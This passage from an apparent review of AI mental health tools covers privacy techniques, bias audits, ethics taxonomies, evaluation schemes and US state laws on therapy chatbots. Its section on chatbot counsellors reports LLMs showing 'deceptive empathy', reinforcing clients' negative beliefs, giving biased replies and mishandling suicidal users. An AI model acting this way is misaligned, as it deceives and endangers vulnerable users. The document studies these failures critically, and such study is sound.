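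The derived features that Shani and Stade propose to share range from word counts to embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a passage. Word counts reveal relatively little but lose the order of the words, so "I wasn't sad, I was angry" looks the same as "I was sad, I wasn't angry". Embeddings preserve much more, which helps attackers as well as researchers. In *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues (2023) reconstructed 92% of short passages exactly from their embeddings, and recovered full names from embeddings of clinical notes. A hospital therefore can't assume that embeddings are anonymous.

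A secure research environment keeps the original text, so researchers can investigate suspicious labels. They log in to a computer that the data's custodian controls, run their analyses there and take out only results that the custodian has checked. South London and Maudsley, a British mental health trust, gives approved researchers access to de-identified records this way. But approvals are slow, computing power is limited and outsiders have difficulty repeating the work. Researchers also can't usually send the records to a commercial LLM, much as Lin couldn't with the DAIC-WOZ interviews.

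Synthetic data can be shared more freely than real records. A model learns the patterns in real records and generates invented patients with similar patterns. Common patterns, such as the link between insomnia and depression, may survive, but rare ones tend to disappear, and a generator that reproduces rare patterns too closely may be copying a real person. Stadler, Oprisanu and Troncoso (2022), in *Synthetic Data – Anonymisation Groundhog Day*, found that synthetic datasets either failed to prevent privacy attacks or lost much of their usefulness, and that it was hard to predict which. Invented interviews are useful for testing software, but they can't validate a measure of depression because they contain only what the generator has learned about how depressed people talk.

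In federated learning, patient records stay in each hospital. A central server sends every hospital a copy of the model, each hospital trains it on its own patients, and the server averages the changes, usually giving more weight to hospitals with more patients. Attackers can sometimes reconstruct training data from these changes, so federated learning needs further protection. Researchers also can't read the records to check whether, for example, one hospital diagnoses depression by interview and another takes its diagnoses from billing codes. If three hospitals have 10,000 patients each and a clinic serving a minority community has 500, weighting by number of patients gives the clinic's changes only 1.6% of the total weight.

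### Personal data for bias audits

A company that doesn't know its users' race, sex or sexuality can't compare its error rates across those groups. But collecting this information would mean storing users' sexuality with records of their suicidal thoughts. It also goes against data minimisation, the principle that an organisation should hold only the personal data it needs.

The most respectful option is to ask people and let them refuse, but those who answer may differ from those who don't. Suppose a classifier finds 80% of true cases among gay users who are open about their sexuality and 50% among those who conceal it. If only the first group answers, the audit will show a sensitivity of 80%. If the two groups have equal numbers of cases, the true figure across both is 65%. In Coley's study, patients with no recorded race had the highest suicide rate, and the models were poor at ranking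 them by risk. An audit restricted to patients whose race was on record would have missed this.

A company can instead infer the missing information. American auditors often estimate race from surnames and neighbourhoods, but this works badly where racial groups have the same surnames and live in the same areas. Sexuality can't be estimated from an address in this way, so a company would have to guess it from what people write.

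Guesses about who belongs to a small group are especially unreliable, for the same reason as suicide predictions. In a hypothetical service with 10,000 users, 500 are gay, and software correctly identifies 90% of gay users and 90% of straight users. It labels 450 gay users and 950 straight users as gay, so the company has created 1,400 sensitive labels, about two-thirds of them wrong. If a risk classifier's real sensitivity is 50% for gay users and 70% for straight users, an audit using these labels will measure about 64% and 70%, a gap of about 6 points instead of 20. This assumes that the groups have equal base rates and that the two programs' errors are unrelated.

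An outside auditor can keep the demographic data away from the company. The company sends each user's score under a code number, and the auditor matches it to demographic data the user supplied separately and returns only the results for each group. Some users won't take part and some records won't match, so the sample may still be skewed. The auditor's file could also be stolen. Results for very small groups can identify people, so the auditor may have to withhold them, even though those groups may most need checking.

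Tests with invented cases avoid these problems, because researchers can change the identity in a message without knowing anything about real users. McCalla and colleagues found large differences in diagnosis this way. But such tests can't detect failures like the one Rai and colleagues found, where the signals the models relied on were mostly missing from the language of real Black users. To detect that, researchers need real people who have agreed to state their race.

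### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much a published result can depend on any one person. It adds random noise to a calculation so that the results would be almost as likely without that person's record. Let *A* and *B* be two datasets that differ in one person's record, and let *M* be the randomised calculation. *M* is differentially private if, for every such pair and every set of results *S*:

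probability that *M*(*A*) is in *S* ≤ *e*^ε × probability that *M*(*B*) is in *S*

The parameter ε (epsilon) sets how strong the protection is. At ε = 0.1, one person's record can make any result at most 1.11 times as likely. The limit rises to 2.7 times at ε = 1 and almost 3,000 times at ε = 8, which is a very weak guarantee.

A survey with coin tosses illustrates differential privacy. A mental health service asks its clients whether they are gay or bisexual. Each client secretly tosses a coin and answers truthfully if it lands heads. If it lands tails, the client tosses again and answers "yes" for heads and "no" for tails. Someone whose true answer is yes therefore says yes 75% of the time, and someone whose true answer is no says yes 25% of the time. Since either person could give either answer, no single answer proves whether a client is gay or bisexual. A "yes" is three times as likely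 from the first person as from the second, so *e*^ε = 3 and ε is about 1.1.

The service can still estimate the total, because the share of "yes" answers should equal 25% plus half the true share. If 30% say yes, about 10% of clients are gay or bisexual. With 10,000 clients, the estimate remains useful, although the coin tosses widen the 95% margin of error from 0.6 percentage points to 1.8. With only 100 clients, the margin grows from about 6 points to 18, which makes the estimate almost useless.

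Small groups face a similar problem when developers train models. The standard privacy method limits how much any one record can change the model at each step and then adds noise. A pattern shared by thousands of records survives because they all push the model in the same direction, but a pattern found in only 20 records may be lost in the noise. The limit also tends to reduce the influence of unusual records the most, because they would otherwise have changed the model most.

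In *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*, Bagdasaryan, Poursaeed and Shmatikov (2019) found that training models with differential privacy reduced accuracy most for under-represented groups. A model that classified gender from photographs was already less accurate for Black faces, and private training widened the gap. In *Chasing Your Long Tails*, Suriyakumar, Papernot and colleagues (2021) predicted deaths in intensive care. Under strict privacy, the AUC of their simplest model fell from about 0.82 to 0.60, and the largest demographic groups gained disproportionate influence over the predictions.

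More data and a looser privacy guarantee reduce the damage to accuracy and fairness. In *Preserving fairness and diagnostic accuracy in private large-scale AI models for medical imaging*, Tayebi Arasteh, Ziller and colleagues (2024) trained models on more than 190,000 chest X-rays. At an ε of about 8, the average AUC fell only from about 0.90 to 0.87, and private training mostly did not widen the gaps between age groups or between sexes. None of these experiments used mental health conversations. Suicide models have far fewer positive cases in each minority group, so their results may be closer to those from intensive care.

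### Choices that technology can't make

Technology can help most with the conflict over clinical data. Secure research environments already let researchers train models on good labels without publishing anyone's therapy records. This benefits both patients and researchers, though it takes some time and money. The conflict over audits is harder to resolve, because a smaller ε gives each member of a minority group stronger privacy but makes it harder to see whether a tool is failing the group. No formula gives the right balance, and the group's members have the best claim to choose it because they bear both risks.

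Better software would do least to resolve the conflict between privacy and safety in alerts about suicidal users. A perfect classifier would spare families false alarms and remove the need for a stranger to check the conversation, but it would not settle whether to alert anyone when a suicidal 16-year-old asks for secrecy.

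## What taxonomies of ethical risk propose

Developers must make ethical choices before a tool goes into use, and few of them have training in ethics. Researchers have tried to help by compiling taxonomies, organised lists of the ways a tool can cause harm. Shelby, Rismani and colleagues (2022) argue in *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* that understanding the range of possible harms helps practitioners anticipate the consequences of what they build.

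A list of risks is useful because people tend to overlook risks they would never face themselves. For example, a developer who has never hidden a diagnosis from an employer may not think to ask who can see a depression score. The Scholarly Kitchen (2023), a blog about academic publishing, advises researchers to discuss their projects with people who have different life experiences.

The main taxonomies differ in what a developer is supposed to do about a risk. Some list open questions to discuss, while others list questions to answer in writing or tests to run.

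### Predictions from social media

*A Taxonomy of Ethical Tensions in Inferring Mental Health States* (Chancellor, Birnbaum and colleagues, 2019) sorts the problems of predicting mental illness from people's posts into three areas: review by ethics committees, research methods, and the effects on patients, clinicians and others with a stake in the predictions.

Ethics committees at universities and hospitals must approve most research on people before it begins. Under US federal rules, a study involves human subjects if researchers interact with living people or use private information that could identify them. A study of public posts usually does neither, so committees tend to treat it as outside their remit. *A Systematic Review of Ethics Disclosures in Predictive Mental Health Research* (Ajmani, Chancellor and colleagues, 2023) quotes a paper that sought no approval because the data were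 public and the "researchers had no interaction with the users". No committee then considers whether people who wrote about feeling worthless would object to being scored for depression.

Even in a full review, committees weigh the risks to the people in the study and, under US rules, are supposed to disregard the long-range effects of applying the findings. A committee can approve a study of 200 volunteers without considering the millions of people a company might later score with the resulting model. A company that develops a tool with its own money often doesn't need a committee's approval.

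Machine learning researchers have widened this gap by traditionally downloading large public datasets without dealing with the people in them. Chancellor, Baumer and De Choudhury (2019), in *Who is the “Human” in Human-Centered Machine Learning*, examined 55 papers on predicting mental health and found five ways of describing the people whose posts the papers used. A single paper might describe the same people as patients, persons and data. The three researchers warn that this mixture can dehumanise the people the research is supposed to help.

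The taxonomy's second area, research methods, includes construct validity, bias, privacy and whether anyone can interpret a model's output. Birnbaum and De Choudhury had seen the validity problem when they helped run the experiment in which models trained on proxy labels failed on diagnosed patients.

In the third area, Chancellor and colleagues accept that predictions could lead to earlier treatment, but they warn that predictions could be wrong or opaque and that people could use them without being accountable to anyone. An employer who screened applicants' posts for depression would be an example.

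De Choudhury summarises the taxonomy's three calls to action. The first is for researchers to design algorithms together with clinicians and the people whose health the algorithms predict. The second is for researchers to publish their design decisions and for the field to agree on best practices. The third is for researchers to consider the consequences of their work from the start, including those that ethics committees normally ignore.

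Some projects have followed part of this advice. Since 2018, De Choudhury has worked with clinicians at Northwell Health, an American health system, to predict psychosis relapses. More than 350 patients agreed to share their Facebook archives and medical records, so the researchers had both consent and clinical labels. But patients can agree to share their data and still have little say in what researchers build. In *Missed Opportunities for Human-Centered AI Research*, Yoo, Woo and colleagues (2024) studied a seemingly successful collaboration on mental health AI and concluded that its participants still needed to understand one another's perspectives better. They recommend treating people who donate data as experts in their own right.

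An earlier example shows how much a taxonomy depends on its sources. In *Ethical Issues in Using Twitter for Public Health Surveillance and Research*, Conway (2014) sorted the ethical concerns in 13 articles into ten categories. Privacy was by far the largest, with 16 subcategories. One of these was the danger of wrongly labelling someone as ill, which Chancellor and colleagues later treated mainly as a problem of validity. Conway had no category for tools that work worse for some groups, presumably because the 13 articles did not discuss this problem. Conway then helped run focus groups to learn what users thought, and Mikal and colleagues reported the results in 2016.

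### Checklists and hazard labels

*Canada Protocol* (Mörch, Gupta and Mishara, 2019) turns general concerns into a form to fill in, intended for developers who feel overwhelmed by ethical risks and unqualified to deal with them. The researchers collected 329 recommendations, mostly from international reports on AI ethics, and discarded those that were irrelevant to mental health or too technical. They then used a Delphi consultation, in which experts comment on a draft over several rounds. Sixteen experts took part in the first round and eight in the second, after which 38 items remained.

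| Category | Items | Example of what a developer must describe |
|---|---|---|
| Description of the system | 8 | The evidence for any claimed benefit |
| Privacy and transparency | 8 | Who is legally accountable for the system's decisions |
| Security | 6 | Which people and organisations can see the data |
| Health-related risks | 8 | The plan for a suicidal crisis |
| Biases | 8 | Likely detection errors, their extent and their consequences |

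The checklist is broad and practical, but none of its items sets a maximum error rate or forbids any use of data. Mörch and colleagues deliberately omitted such limits, taking inspiration from PRISMA, a 27-item checklist for systematic reviews that they describe as favouring guidance over sanctions.

Data Hazards is a simpler scheme in which researchers attach warning labels to a project and write down how they will reduce each risk. The University of Bristol's *The Data Hazards of mental health prediction* applies it to models that infer mental health from social media. One label warns that a tool "ranks or classifies people". In response, the researchers chose to predict a continuous score, as Shani and Stade recommend on scientific grounds, instead of whether someone has an illness. Another label warns that someone could use the models on people who were never in the study and had not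 consented. A continuous score doesn't reduce that risk, because anyone who obtains a model can run it on other people's posts.

### Fifteen violations by chatbot counsellors

Researchers can judge chatbots by the ethics codes that already exist for human therapists. In *How LLM Counselors Violate Ethical Standards in Mental Health Practice* (2025), Iftikhar, Xiao and colleagues compared chatbots' behaviour with professional standards, chiefly those of the American Psychological Association.

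For 18 months, Iftikhar followed seven peer counsellors (trained volunteers or workers who support others by text) as they tried to make LLMs deliver CBT. The counsellors wrote instructions for the models, held 110 sessions in which they were the clients, and met weekly to discuss what had gone wrong.

The team also simulated 27 sessions from published conversations between clients and human counsellors. They gave an LLM the conversation up to a client's message and had it write the next reply. Three licensed psychologists looked for ethical violations in these sessions. From the counsellors' and psychologists' comments on all 137 sessions, the researchers derived 15 types of violation, grouped into five themes.

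| Theme | Typical behaviour |
|---|---|
| Lack of contextual understanding | Gives generic advice that ignores the client's life |
| Poor therapeutic collaboration | Dominates the conversation or reinforces the client's negative beliefs |
| Deceptive empathy | Says "I understand" and creates a false sense of connection |
| Unfair discrimination | Gives biased or culturally insensitive replies |
| Lack of safety and crisis management | Handles suicidal feelings badly |

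In several sessions, for example, the chatbot labelled completely different thoughts as "black-and-white thinking", a stock term in CBT. The association's code requires psychologists to base their work on the knowledge of their discipline, which includes adapting treatment to the individual, so a chatbot can practise badly even if it follows a therapy manual closely.

Deceptive empathy is the most debatable theme. Human counsellors also learn to use phrases such as "I hear you", and someone who knows they are talking to software may take the words as politeness. Such phrases are deceptive only if they lead users to believe that the software cares about or understands them. This study could not establish how often that happens, because none of its sessions involved a real client talking to a chatbot.

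Another limit is that the study was qualitative, so it shows that these violations occur but not how common they are. In the simulated sessions, the client's words came from an old conversation, so the client could not respond to the chatbot. The models tested, including GPT-3, GPT-4, Llama 3.2 and Claude 3, are now old. The framework also has no theme for confidentiality, a central duty of human therapists, presumably because the researchers studied the models' responses, not what happens to the transcripts.

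Human therapists can be held accountable for such failures. A psychologist who repeatedly mishandled suicidal clients, for example, could face a licensing board and a malpractice claim. But for LLM counsellors, "there are no established regulatory frameworks", Iftikhar said in a statement quoted by IFLScience.

### Evaluation by type of tool

Researchers who build mental health tools often omit the tests that would reveal these problems. In *Responsible Evaluation of AI for Mental Health*, Arnaout, Goel and colleagues (2026) reviewed 135 mental health papers from five years of leading language processing conferences. Half used only technical measures such as accuracy, F1 or word overlap with a reference answer. More than a third did not discuss the limits of their evaluation.

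Just over half of the papers included no human evaluation (52% in the paper's table, 54% in its text). A more important ambiguity is whether the 29% that used human evaluators but no mental health experts is a share of all 135 papers (39 papers) or only of those with human evaluation (about 19).

Arnaout and colleagues argue that the right tests depend on what a tool is for. They distinguish tools that assess people, tools that intervene and tools that summarise information for clinicians or researchers. For each type they set out questions about validity, reliability, implementation (whether the tool works in real settings) and maintenance (whether it keeps working). The table summarises their scheme.

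| | Assessment, such as a depression screener | Intervention, such as a therapy chatbot | Information synthesis, such as session summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validity | Does it agree with other measures of the same construct, and less with measures of different ones? | Does it produce the intended change without adverse effects? | Are the summaries accurate and unbiased? |
| Reliability | Does it work equally well over time and across populations? | Is the effect the same over time and across populations? | Does it work in different services and situations? |
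| Implementation | Does it fit clinical routines and improve diagnosis? | Do symptoms improve in everyday use? | Do clinicians find it useful? |
| Maintenance | Does it stay accurate, and does labelling people cause harm? | Do the benefits last, and do new risks emerge? | Do clinicians rely on it too much or lose skills? |

One of the paper's five case studies shows why validity takes more than one test. Researchers trained models to estimate depression and worry from people's written answers, and the scores correlated well with standard questionnaires (0.60 to 0.79). But when they used the same answers to assess both conditions, the depression and worry scores correlated even more strongly with each other (0.88 to 0.95). The models could detect distress but did not distinguish depression from worry well, which is the problem Campbell and Fiske's discriminant test was designed to find.

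Another case shows the value of checking results by group. A team tested an online tool for reframing negative thoughts with 15,531 users and found that it worked less well for those aged 13 to 17, so they made its suggestions simpler and more casual. In a follow-up trial, teenagers found the new version more helpful and other groups did no worse. Over 160,000 people have since used the tool. The team did this work before the taxonomy existed, so the case supports checking for unequal benefits but does not show that the taxonomy leads developers to do it.

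Arnaout and colleagues describe three stages: technical validation, evaluation with people, and deployment. They do not expect a prototype to meet the standards of a product in use. Of 60 papers they sampled, 68% were at the first stage, 32% at the second and none at the third. Matching the tests to the stage is sensible, because a small laboratory can't measure years of clinical use. They acknowledge that the scheme lacks detailed metrics, and nobody has yet tested whether using it produces better tools.

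### One failure under three schemes

A hypothetical case shows what these taxonomies can achieve. A company sells clinics a program that screens patients' messages for depression. Of 1,000 depressed patients, 900 belong to the majority group and 100 to a minority. The program detects 720 of the 900 (a sensitivity of 80%) but only 40 of the 100 (40%). The overall sensitivity of 76% hides this difference. The company also sends patients' scores to a marketing firm.

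| Scheme | Missed minority patients | Shared scores | Who is expected to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chancellor and colleagues | Raised as a question of validity and bias | Raised as a question of privacy and misuse | Researchers |
| Canada Protocol | Company describes errors and any risk of discrimination | Company names everyone with access | The company, which must say who is legally accountable |
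| Arnaout and colleagues | Evaluators compare results across populations | No item on privacy | Whoever evaluates the tool |

Researchers who followed the advice of Chancellor and colleagues would involve minority patients in the design. Those patients might explain that they describe distress differently, and would probably object to the marketing deal. Their input could prevent both failures. But a company that publishes no papers and needs no ethics approval has little reason to follow advice meant for researchers.

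With the Canada Protocol, the company could answer every item truthfully without discovering that it was missing minority patients. It could report its 76% sensitivity under "Detection". Under "Exclusion & discrimination", it could say it knew of no problem, because it had never calculated results by group. The protocol works better for the shared scores, since the company would have to name the marketing firm and say whether the data identified patients. Mörch and colleagues also intended the checklist for professionals considering using AI, so a clinic could demand a completed copy and refuse to buy.

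The protocol also includes an item on how users can complain. That might help a patient who learned about the marketing firm, but patients whose depression the program missed would have no way of knowing about the error.

The scheme by Arnaout and colleagues is the most likely to reveal the missed patients, because it calls for comparing results across populations. With 100 depressed minority patients in the test, the 95% margin of error on the 40% would be about 10 percentage points, so the gap would be clear. With only ten, the margin would be about 30 points and the evaluators might miss the gap. A developer might also put off the comparison, because Arnaout and colleagues list equity among deployment-stage concerns. The comparison should come much earlier, since it often needs only the test results and a record of each patient's group.

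The same scheme would probably not expose the marketing deal. Its closest item concerns whether patients and clinicians find the data collection acceptable, and patients can't object to a transfer they don't know about.

A clinic would therefore benefit from combining the comparison across populations with the Canada Protocol's item on access to data. It would still have to add its own limits, such as a maximum gap in sensitivity and a ban on sharing scores without the patient's permission, and give a named person the authority to switch the program off.

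### Whether practice has changed

Studies of published papers give some idea of whether researchers follow this kind of advice. Taylor and Pagliari (2017) found 156 health studies that used social media data. Only 50 mentioned ethical concepts, and most of those simply stated that a committee had approved the study or that it did not need consent.

Ajmani and colleagues examined 129 papers on predicting mental illness from social media, published between 2013 and 2022, and checked each for 13 kinds of ethical disclosure. The table shows eight of the 13.

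| What the paper mentioned | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Who was included in the data | 96% |
| Changes to personal details in quotations or examples | 81% |
| Where the data came from, and whether they were public | 71% |
| Possible harms | 50% |
| An ethics committee | 39% |
| Consent | 24% |
| How the researchers stored the data | 9% |
| Any plan to inform the people studied | 8% |

Researchers most often disclosed what others would need to repeat the experiment. They said much less about the people whose posts they had used.

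The average paper made 5.33 of the 13 disclosures (about 41%) in 2013 and 6.83 (about 53%) in 2021 and 2022. Ajmani and colleagues calculated that the average had risen by 2.76 percentage points a year since 2014, and that at this rate it would reach 75% in 2031. This date depends heavily on the starting year. From 2013 to 2022, the average rose by only about 1.3 points a year, and at that rate it would reach 75% in about 2040.

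The share of papers that explained how the authors would share data rose from 11% in 2013 to 83% in 2022, but statements about consent never became common. Disclosures about the people studied declined even in the most thorough papers, with the highest share in any one paper falling from 83% to 50% over the same period.

Several papers published between 2015 and 2022 claimed that asking social media users for consent might coerce them. This is an odd claim, because researchers ask for consent so that people can refuse. Ajmani and colleagues found no further justification for it, and they worry that later researchers will cite these papers as a reason not to ask.

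The review can't show whether taxonomies caused the overall improvement. Several conferences began requiring ethics statements during the same period, and the review had no comparison group. Chancellor and De Choudhury also co-wrote both the 2019 taxonomy and the review, so they were partly assessing the uptake of their own recommendations. A better test would compare similar conferences that did and did not adopt a checklist, and measure what researchers did as well as what they reported.

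Later evidence is mixed. The systematic review *Methodologies for Monitoring Mental Health on Twitter* notes that all previous reviews had raised ethics as an ongoing concern, especially the use of people's data without their knowledge. Arnaout and colleagues found that clinical experts took part in more evaluations over the past year, but half the papers in their sample still used only technical measures.

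Clinicians and developers have begun to use taxonomies of chatbot risks. In *Ethical decision-making for large language model use*, Fulmer, Xiong and colleagues (2026) turned the five themes of Iftikhar and colleagues into questions for therapists whose clients use chatbots. A therapist might check whether the chatbot gives generic advice or dominates the conversation. The therapist then rates the risk as low, moderate or high, and a high rating calls for prompt intervention.

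Fulmer and colleagues advise therapists to treat the themes as prompts for inquiry, not as evidence that a client has been harmed. They also add the question of whether clients understand how a company may store and use what they disclose, which the original framework omits. Responsibility may lie with the therapist, the developer or the organisation that provides the chatbot, but therapists remain responsible for their own decisions. The model is a proposal, and its effect on clients is unknown.

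A taxonomy of risks can also be used to test products. *Assessing Risks of Large Language Models in Mental Health Support* (2026) presents a detailed list of risks and measures of care quality for AI psychotherapy. The researchers built 15 simulated patients, which clinicians checked, and had them talk to six AI models over several sessions. They found critical failures, including one they call "AI psychosis". Like VERA-MH, this approach depends on how realistic the simulated patients are, but its results are harder to dismiss than a developer's description of its own product.

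### Disclosure without protection

Critics can argue that checklists reward people for describing risks instead of reducing them. Ajmani and colleagues deliberately counted whether a paper mentioned a topic, not whether its authors had acted well. Their count therefore includes one paper's ethics section, which stated that its public data and methods "do not involve any ethical or moral issues", although that statement protects nobody.

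The invented screening company could likewise complete all 38 items of the Canada Protocol and change nothing. The completed form might even make matters worse if a clinic took it as proof of safety. A company can also answer honestly and still be wrong. Ajmani and colleagues cite research in which developers struggled to produce accurate privacy labels, which are short summaries of what an app does with users' data.

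Outsiders can't correct a problem they don't know about. Eight of the 129 papers that Ajmani and colleagues reviewed used eRisk, a well-known dataset for detecting depression and other conditions. Its makers had chosen the healthy comparison group from people who had posted shortly before the data was collected. A model could therefore tell the groups apart by the dates of their posts, without learning anything about mental illness. Because one research team knew how the makers had chosen the comparison group, it was able to notice the problem, remove the dates from its own models and warn the organisers.

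Disclosure can also have legal consequences. BetterHelp's written promises gave the FTC grounds to act when the company shared its clients' data. Being asked to consider a risk may also help a developer who would not have thought of it, even if nobody else reads the answer.

This reply is strongest for published research, because other scientists can inspect the methods and may reuse the data, but it still depends on someone reading carefully. Of the eight papers that used eRisk, only one mentioned the problem with the dates, while others just linked to the dataset. Journals could make disclosure more effective by refusing to publish a paper on a screening tool unless it reports the tool's sensitivity for each major group in the data.

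Such requirements might lead a developer with few minority patients to exclude them from the study, because it can't estimate sensitivity for them precisely. A journal could instead accept an imprecise estimate if the authors reported the margin of error and limited their claims to the groups they had tested. A company that sells its tool without publishing anything doesn't have to satisfy a journal, so its answers may go unread unless a buyer or regulator demands them.

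## Which safeguards the law requires

US states began requiring safeguards from chatbot companies in 2025. The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts about 126 chatbot bills in 37 states in 2026. The state laws limit who may offer therapy, or dictate what a chatbot must disclose and how it must respond to a suicidal user. Medical device law can require a developer to prove that a product works before selling it, but that law doesn't cover most chatbots. Privacy laws such as HIPAA and the GDPR also apply.

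### Who may offer therapy

Illinois has the strictest rules. Its *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act*, in force since August 2025, forbids anyone to offer therapy to the public, including through internet-based AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it. The Act defines therapy as any service to diagnose, treat or improve a person's mental health. It exempts religious counselling, peer support and self-help materials that don't purport to be therapy.

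The Act also restricts licensed professionals. A psychologist may use AI to schedule appointments or keep notes, but needs the client's written consent if this involves recording or transcribing sessions. The psychologist may not let AI hold therapeutic conversations with clients, make independent therapeutic decisions or "detect emotions or mental states". It therefore seems illegal for a psychologist to have an LLM estimate a client's depression from a transcript, however accurate the estimate. The Act's definition of a licensed professional excludes physicians, so this restriction doesn't appear to apply to a psychiatrist who uses a suicide risk score.

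The Nevada Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 406* (2025) forbids a company to state or imply that its system can provide professional mental health care, or to call it a therapist, counsellor or doctor. It also bans systems "specifically programmed" to do what would count as professional care if a person did it. That wording covers a purpose-built therapy chatbot but probably not ChatGPT, even when both give the same advice. The law allows clinicians to use AI only for administrative support.

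Utah permits and regulates mental health chatbots. Companies may not sell or share what users type, with some exceptions, and the Utah Legislature's *Utah Code* (2025) bars them from using it to choose or tailor adverts. According to AGORA's *Utah HB 452 (Artificial Intelligence Amendments 2025)* (2025), a company with a detailed compliance policy gains a legal defence. The policy must cover testing, accuracy reviews and steps to prevent discrimination against users.

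The table combines the statutes with details from Moen (2026), in *state laws on ai therapy and mental-health chatbots*.

| | Illinois | Nevada | Utah |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approach | Only licensed professionals may offer therapy | No claims to provide care, no purpose-built systems | Chatbots allowed under conditions |
| In force | August 2025 | 1 July 2025 | 7 May 2025 |
| Maximum penalty per violation | $10,000 | $15,000 | $2,500 |
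| Enforcer | Professional regulation department | Public and behavioral health division | Consumer protection division |

A licence is only a rough substitute for evidence of validity, because it shows that a person has been trained but not that a tool works. Nevada comes closer to requiring such evidence, but only in two cases. Clinicians must independently check the accuracy of AI output for billing, session files and notes, and the state's education department must write a policy that includes a way to examine the "accuracy and efficacy" of AI that school counsellors use. Public schools may not use AI to do a counsellor's mental health work. It is unclear whether that rule covers monitoring software such as Gaggle, which flags students but doesn't counsel them.

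Neither the Illinois nor the Nevada law covers bias, and Utah's includes it only as part of an optional company policy. Privacy is better covered. Utah limits the sale of data, and Illinois requires consent, which users can't give just by accepting general terms of use.

### How many states ban AI therapy

Published counts differ because they mix bans with other rules. Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026) named eight states in *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers*, published in September 2026. Ruder (2026) listed seven in *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots*, published in Becker's Hospital Review that November. Two weeks before Ruder, Moen listed six states with laws on AI therapy. The Professions Cloud's *State AI Therapy Laws in 2026* (2026) lists a different six.

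| State | Ruder | Moen | Tobey and colleagues | What the law does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois | Yes | Yes | Yes | Reserves therapy for licensed professionals |
| Rhode Island | Yes | Yes | Yes | Copies most of the Illinois model |
| Vermont | Yes | Yes | Yes | Has its own version of the Illinois model |
| Nevada | Yes | Yes | Yes | Bans claims and purpose-built systems |
| Tennessee | Yes | Yes | Yes | Bans advertising AI as a qualified professional |
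| Utah | No | Yes | Yes | Permits and regulates chatbots |
| Maine | Yes | No | Yes | Covers mental health chatbots specifically |
| Delaware | No | No | Yes | Covers mental health chatbots specifically |
| Colorado | Yes | No | No | Limits claims to be a licensed professional, from 2027 |

Illinois, Nevada, Rhode Island and Vermont clearly ban a service. Tennessee bans only a claim about the service, so a company there can offer the same chatbot if it describes it differently. Utah has no ban. Moen included only laws he could read on official sites, which may be why his list omits Maine, Delaware and Colorado. The Colorado entry in the last column describes the state's general chatbot law, but Ruder may have meant another measure.

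### What a chatbot must disclose

A second group of laws covers companion chatbots, which can sustain something like a relationship with the user. Tobey and colleagues count 12 states with such laws. Those in New York, California and Hawaii are already in force, and the rest take effect in 2027. All 12 require the company to tell users that they are talking to AI.

Laws differ on when a chatbot must disclose that it is AI. Under the Utah Legislature's *13-72a-203 Disclosure requirements* (2025), a mental health chatbot must do so before first use, when a user returns after seven days away, and whenever a user asks. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), in force since January 2026, requires a notice only if a reasonable person would otherwise think the chatbot was human. But if the company knows that the user is a minor, it must always disclose that the chatbot is AI and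 remind the user to take a break at least every three hours. The EU's AI Act also has a disclosure rule, which applies from August 2026.

Whether ChatGPT counts as a companion chatbot in California is disputed. A California legislative analysis contrasted general-use models such as ChatGPT and Gemini with products marketed as companions, such as Replika. But SB 243 defines companion chatbots by what they can do, and covers any system that can meet a user's social needs over repeated conversations. Eichen and Leong (2026) conclude in *Adam's Law* that this definition probably includes some general-purpose chatbots. McQue (2026) reported in *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* that technology firms were trying to write state safety rules that would exempt some of their main products.

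Disclosure might reduce the false sense of connection that Iftikhar and colleagues call deceptive empathy. It does little to address validity or bias, because a user who knows that a chatbot is software still doesn't know how often it misses suicidal thoughts, or whether it does so more often with people like themselves. None of these disclosure rules requires a company to publish such figures.

### How a chatbot must respond to suicidal users

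SB 243 requires companies that run companion chatbots to have a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm. They must refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service as part of this protocol, and they must publish the details of the protocol. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

From 1 July 2027, companies must also report each year to California's Office of Suicide Prevention, which will publish the data. Each report must include the number of crisis referrals in the previous calendar year and a description of the company's protocols, but no personal information about users.

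The same part of the law requires "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation", but doesn't define them or specify a scale, minimum accuracy or validation study. This requirement has no start date of its own, so it has arguably applied since January 2026. A company could cite the C-SSRS, but that is a set of questions for a person to answer. Grading unprompted messages with it is a different task, which the moderation service tested by Krishnan and colleagues did poorly.

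The published referral counts will therefore be hard to interpret. Suppose two companies each have a million users, 1,000 of whom express suicidal thoughts in a year. The first company's classifier finds 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. The second company's finds 50% and wrongly flags 0.1%. If each flagged user gets one referral, the first company reports 10,890 and the second 1,499. The first appears to have about seven times as many suicidal users, although both have 1,000 and the first found almost twice as many of them. To interpret the counts, the state would need each company's sensitivity and PPV, checked by clinicians on a sample of conversations.

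The law may also encourage the wrong behaviour. Companies have to report their protocols for prohibiting responses "about suicidal ideation or actions with the user", which could lead them to have the chatbot give a phone number and drop the subject. A chatbot that gives the referral can comply with SB 243 even if it never asks whether the person is suicidal, a common failure in the VERA-MH tests.

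According to Tobey and colleagues, other states, including Colorado, Georgia and Oregon, also require escalation procedures for users with repeated or severe signs of crisis. Oregon companies must draw on clinical best practice when deciding how to help someone who remains suicidal after a referral. Hawaii also requires evidence-based measurement. The Associated Press' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026) reported in October that New York was adding wider restrictions to protect children.

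These duties can conflict with privacy. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* points out that companies may have to analyse and keep sensitive conversations to find users at risk. SB 243 removes names from the annual reports but does not limit how long a company may store the conversations behind them.

### Adam's Law

California went further for children in September 2026 with Senate Bill 1119, known as Adam's Law. It is named after Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who died by suicide in 2025 and whose parents are suing OpenAI. Lecher (2026) reported in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* that OpenAI supported the bill.

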